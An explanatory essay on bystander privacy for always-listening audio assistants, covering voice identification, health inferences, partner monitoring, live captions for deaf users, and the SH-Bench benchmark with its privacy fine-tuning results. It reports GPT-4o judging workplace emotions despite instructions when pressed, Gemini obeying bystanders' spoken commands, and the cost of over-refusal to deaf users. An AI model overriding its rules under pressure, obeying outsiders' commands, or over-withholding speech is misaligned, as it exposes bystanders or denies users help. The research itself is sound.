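An assistant can name people who have chosen to record a voice sample, or repeat a name that the speaker has given. Otherwise, it can say that it doesn't identify people by voice. The difficult case is an acquaintance who has never recorded a sample. Sighted people recognize colleagues without asking permission, and a blind owner might reasonably want the same ability. But his device would have to keep a voiceprint, which could be used to identify the colleague elsewhere if it leaked. Asking each colleague for permission once seems a fair compromise,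 though nobody else in the office has to do so.

### "Does she sound ill?"

The owner may be worried about his friend, or he may be a manager who doubts that an employee is sick, and the assistant can't tell which. Either way, the person he is asking about has an interest in choosing whom to tell about her health and in not having anyone believe a wrong guess about it.

The 2024 GPT-4o System Card separates traits that someone could plausibly determine from audio, such as an accent, from those that nobody could, such as intelligence, religious beliefs or a criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to answer cautiously about the first kind and refuse to guess the second. The share of responses that followed these rules rose from 60% to 84%. Neither list of examples mentions illness, which is hard to classify because a listener can hear that someone is hoarse but not why.

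The assistant could give a partial answer, such as "Her voice is hoarse and she coughed twice. I can't tell why." That reply is safe no matter who asks, so the assistant doesn't have to ask the owner about his relationship to the woman, which he could lie about anyway.

OpenAI's current policies forbid customers from classifying people by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. They also ban inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. But a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. In a study by He et al., GPT-4o had instructions to refuse to judge emotions in a workplace, but it refused for only 43% of 174 clips when pressed to judge whether a law firm's client sounded happy or angry. It refused every time when it received only transcripts.

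People disagree about how much an assistant should tell a parent or carer. If a mother asks whether her baby's cough has changed, describing the change could help her decide whether to call a doctor. If someone has suddenly started slurring their words, the assistant should say that this can be a sign of a stroke and advise calling for help, without claiming to know the cause.

### "What did the couple behind me say?"

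Suppose the owner of a device is in a café and asks its assistant to repeat what a couple nearby just said. He may be curious, or he may have caught his own name or a shouted warning. The couple expected their neighbors to half-hear them and forget, and repeating their conversation to him would violate that expectation. The assistant's most useful check is whether they were speaking to him. It should repeat "Excuse me, is this your bag?" or an announcement to the whole café, and otherwise decline.

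The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, models should not respond to requests for private information about people, but they can answer some requests in part. For example, if a user asks for a mayor's contact details, a model can give the office phone number but not the personal one. A separate rule lets models summarize, translate or otherwise rework sensitive material that the user has supplied, because the user already has access to it.

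A summary of the couple's conversation would tell the owner something new because he didn't hear it, even though he could argue that he supplied it because his device recorded it. The exception fits a talk with his friend much better, since he was there and she was speaking to him.

### Testing whether models ignore bystanders

A model can refuse to repeat the couple's words only if it can tell whose words they are. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called SH-Bench. It has 3,968 recordings, each with a main speaker and one quieter bystander, but only 200 are for testing, and the other 3,768 are for training models.

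For half of the test recordings, pairs of volunteers read out scripts set in a coffee shop, a gym, a shared living area, public transit or a waiting room, and recorded themselves on their own phones and laptops. The researchers made the other half by mixing speech from recorded meetings, with the bystander at a tenth of the main speaker's power. Each recording comes with five questions about each speaker, and each question has five possible answers, one of which is some version of "I don't know".

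The model answers every question under two sets of instructions:

- In **general mode**, it should answer all the questions correctly, whichever speaker they concern.
- In **selective mode**, it receives a description of the main speaker and an instruction to listen only to that person. It should still answer questions about the main speaker, but the right answer to any question about the bystander is "I don't know".

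This gives four accuracy figures, which the researchers combine into a score called Selective Efficacy (SE):

SE = 4 / (1/*M*₉ + 1/*M*ₛ + 1/*B*₉ + 1/*B*ₛ)

Here *M* is accuracy on the main speaker and *B* is accuracy on the bystander, while the subscript 9 stands for general mode and s for selective mode. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calculation is

SE = 4 / (1/97.3 + 1/97.0 + 1/65.5 + 1/59.2) = 4 / 0.05275 = 75.8

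An ordinary average would be 79.8. The formula gives a lower result because it penalizes low figures heavily, so a model can't make up for exposing bystanders by doing well on the main speaker.

| System | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 97.0 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 3B | 96.2 | 95.6 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
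| Voice separation, transcription and GPT-4o | 96.7 | 97.2 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.9 | 96.3 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o with audio | 72.3 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 56.1 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2 | 93.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 95.7 | 32.9 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B after privacy training | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
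| Step-Audio-2-mini after privacy training | 97.4 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |

When instructed to ignore other people, Llama-Omni 2 got only 32.9% of the questions about the main speaker right, down from 95.7% in general mode. It chose "I don't know" for 87.0% of the questions about bystanders, which makes it seem to protect them better than any other untrained model, but apparently the instruction made it answer nearly every question that way. A deaf owner whose assistant behaved like this would miss most of what his friend said.

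A model can also get credit for answering "I don't know" when it has failed to understand the bystander. In selective mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer about bystanders for 68.2% of the questions on real recordings and 50.2% on artificial ones. In general mode, it understood bystanders much less well in the real recordings (54.4%) than in the artificial ones (76.6%). At least some of its right answers in selective mode were therefore probably due to failures to understand speech, and would disappear with better microphones or models.

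### Training a model to keep quiet

Zhan and colleagues used the other 3,768 recordings for what they call bystander privacy fine-tuning. The training set has about 75,000 questions, half of them about bystanders. Each question comes with two instructions, one to answer it and one to refuse if it concerns the bystander, so the model has to learn both who said what and when to keep it private. The researchers adjusted only the language model, not the part that processes sound.

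This raised Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B's score from 63.9 to 90.2, mainly because its accuracy on bystanders in selective mode rose from 47.6% to 93.8%. The model also learned to refuse open questions about bystanders, where it had no list of answers to choose from. Its refusal rate on these rose from 45% to 92%, and it never refused a question about the main speaker.

The real recordings are a fairer test than the artificial ones, which came from the same collection of meetings as the training recordings. Qwen's bystander accuracy in selective mode was 90.0% on the real recordings and 99.6% on the artificial ones. The 90.0% is still a large improvement, but at that rate a device that had to decide many times a day whether to reveal a bystander's words would regularly make mistakes.

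The training also raised Qwen's accuracy on bystanders' speech in general mode from 48.2% to 82.0%, so anyone who ran the model without the privacy instruction would get more of a stranger's conversation than before.

SH-Bench is simpler than a café in several ways. It has only one bystander, and its main results come from multiple-choice questions. Its instructions also describe the main speaker, and some models do much worse without that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bystander accuracy in selective mode fell from 59.2% to 45.6% when it was removed, though the fine-tuned Qwen model's barely changed. When the owner and his friend are talking, both are main speakers. Zhan and colleagues warn that their trained models may fail in that situation.

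Companies have since replaced most of the models in the table, but nobody appears to have published SH-Bench scores for their successors. The closest newer evidence is that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to ignore bystanders' commands, a different task that also depends on distinguishing the wearer from everyone else.

### "Tell me when my partner has visitors"

An owner who asks the assistant to report his partner's visitors may want to know that a nurse has arrived, or he may want to control whom his partner sees. His partner and any visiting friends have an interest in meeting without being reported to him. The assistant may be able to confirm that he holds the account, but this only shows that he controls the device, which may well be true of an abuser too.

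An assistant should refuse to set up a secret alert about a user's partner, because the partner would be unable to object. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which presents an always-listening assistant for a single wearer, acknowledges that other people present can't see or query the profile the assistant keeps. The paper leaves consent and disclosure to whoever deploys such a system, which would be too late for an alert about a partner. OpenAI's policies against monitoring people without authorization also support refusing.

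An assistant should refuse when its owner asks to be told if his partner has a visitor while he is out. It could instead offer a doorbell alert that goes to everyone in the household and keeps no history. This would help with parcels and burglars, but it would still reveal some visits, so the partner should also be able to turn it off. The owner might reword his request as "Tell me if you detect a second voice between nine and five". Checking for the word "partner" would miss this version, so the assistant has to consider what an alert would reveal.

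The device could also ask the partner for permission on the partner's own phone. This works well for a couple expecting a nurse, but a controlling owner can make his partner press "yes". So permission should expire after a day or so, and the partner should be able to withdraw it without the device notifying the owner.

Dementia makes the request much harder to judge. Suppose the partner has twice let in a fraudster and can no longer reliably consent. Some people would allow alerts for the partner's safety, while others would worry that abusers will claim the same exception. It seems reasonable to set up the alerts openly and let another relative see and cancel them, because a genuine carer rarely needs secrecy. This arrangement would not stop an abuser whose relatives take his side.

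### "Caption everything around me, I am deaf"

A deaf owner needs captions to understand a friend, a station announcement or a shout from behind. Refusing to provide them would exclude him from things that other people hear without asking.

The assistant can't verify that an owner who asks for captions is deaf, and it shouldn't try. Demanding proof would burden deaf people every time they set up a device. It is better to design the captions so that someone who lies about being deaf learns little more than he could have overheard. They could appear live, vanish within a minute, leave out names inferred from voices, and cover roughly what a person with normal hearing could make out from the same seat. With those limits, the assistant should start captioning at once, without asking why. If the owner wants to save the text, it should ask him to get the other people's agreement.

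A request to caption "everything around me" includes the couple at the next table, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to include them. Captions don't benefit the couple, and they can make a half-heard conversation perfectly clear. The argument for including the couple is equal access, since hearing people overhear arguments, gossip and warnings, and decide for themselves what to ignore. For live captions, the equal-access argument seems stronger, because the device can't predict which sentence from behind the user will be "Watch out!" That argument doesn't extend to saving what the couple said.

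The harm from excessive caution is easy to underestimate. A privacy filter that wrongly hid one word in 20 would remove about 450 words from an hour of conversation. These errors would probably be most common when several people talk at once, which is when a deaf person most needs help. At a dinner with four friends, a filter built around one main speaker might hide what the other three say. A company should measure how often its assistant wrongly withholds speech as well as how often it exposes a bystander, and deaf users should help decide what error rate is acceptable.

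### Does refusal come too late?

By the time an assistant declines to repeat a conversation, the device has already captured it, and the owner or a court may still be able to get the transcript.

Even after a model has learned to refuse questions about a bystander, the bystander's words can still affect its answers. Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, so the models had to choose among four answers. In selective mode, the fine-tuned Qwen model then answered questions about the bystander correctly 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Step-Audio-2-mini protected the bystander's information better, answering correctly only 28% of the time.

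He et al. propose applying the principle of least privilege, a long-standing computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the information it needs. Before connecting a microphone directly to a language model, a company should ask whether the model needs the sound. The table applies this principle to the requests above.

| Request | What to keep from the language model | What could still go wrong |
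|---|---|---|
| Did the smoke alarm ring? | All audio, since a label and a time are enough | The detector misses the alarm |
| Who is that speaking? | Voiceprints of people who haven't recorded a sample | Someone says the person's name aloud |
| Does she sound ill? | The sound of her voice, unless the task needs it | The model guesses from her words |
| What did the couple say? | Their speech, before anyone transcribes it | The filter mistakes them for the owner's companions |
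| Tell me about my partner's visitors | Any history of doors, footsteps or voices | The owner listens live |
| Caption everything | Captions the owner has already read | He photographs the screen |

Separating voices before transcription is harder than the table suggests. One system in SH-Bench isolated the main speaker, transcribed that speech and passed only the text to GPT-4o. The system still chose "I don't know" for just 49.1% of the questions about bystanders. Better separation would help, but a company would have to test it with several people talking at once.

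The objection is a good reason to collect less, but the assistant should still refuse such requests. Filters will sometimes let the couple's words through, and live captions can't work without a transcript. Refusal also discourages casual curiosity, since someone who idly asks what the next table was discussing may not bother to search exported files after the assistant says no.

### Declining without revealing the answer

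A careless refusal can give away the secret. "I can't discuss her biopsy" reveals the biopsy, and "I can't share that because it's medical" reveals nearly as much.

A refusal can also reveal something through its timing. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that his partner had a visitor this afternoon. If the assistant says "No visitors" on quiet days and declines on the others, declining tells him that someone came. Even if it also declined by mistake on 5% of quiet days, the probability of a visitor after a refusal would be

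0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

If the assistant declines every time, the probability stays at 10%. It should therefore decide whether to decline based on the question alone, before it searches any recordings. Its refusals should use the same wording and take the same time whatever the recordings contain. This means it will sometimes decline when the true answer would have been harmless.

The reply should also be honest. SH-Bench counts "I have no information" and "I cannot answer your question" as equally correct, but the first is false if the device has the information. An owner who later found the transcript would have good reason to distrust the assistant on other subjects, such as smoke alarms. A better reply states the rule: "I only answer questions about conversations you were part of." This is true whatever the couple discussed, and the owner can still ask them directly.
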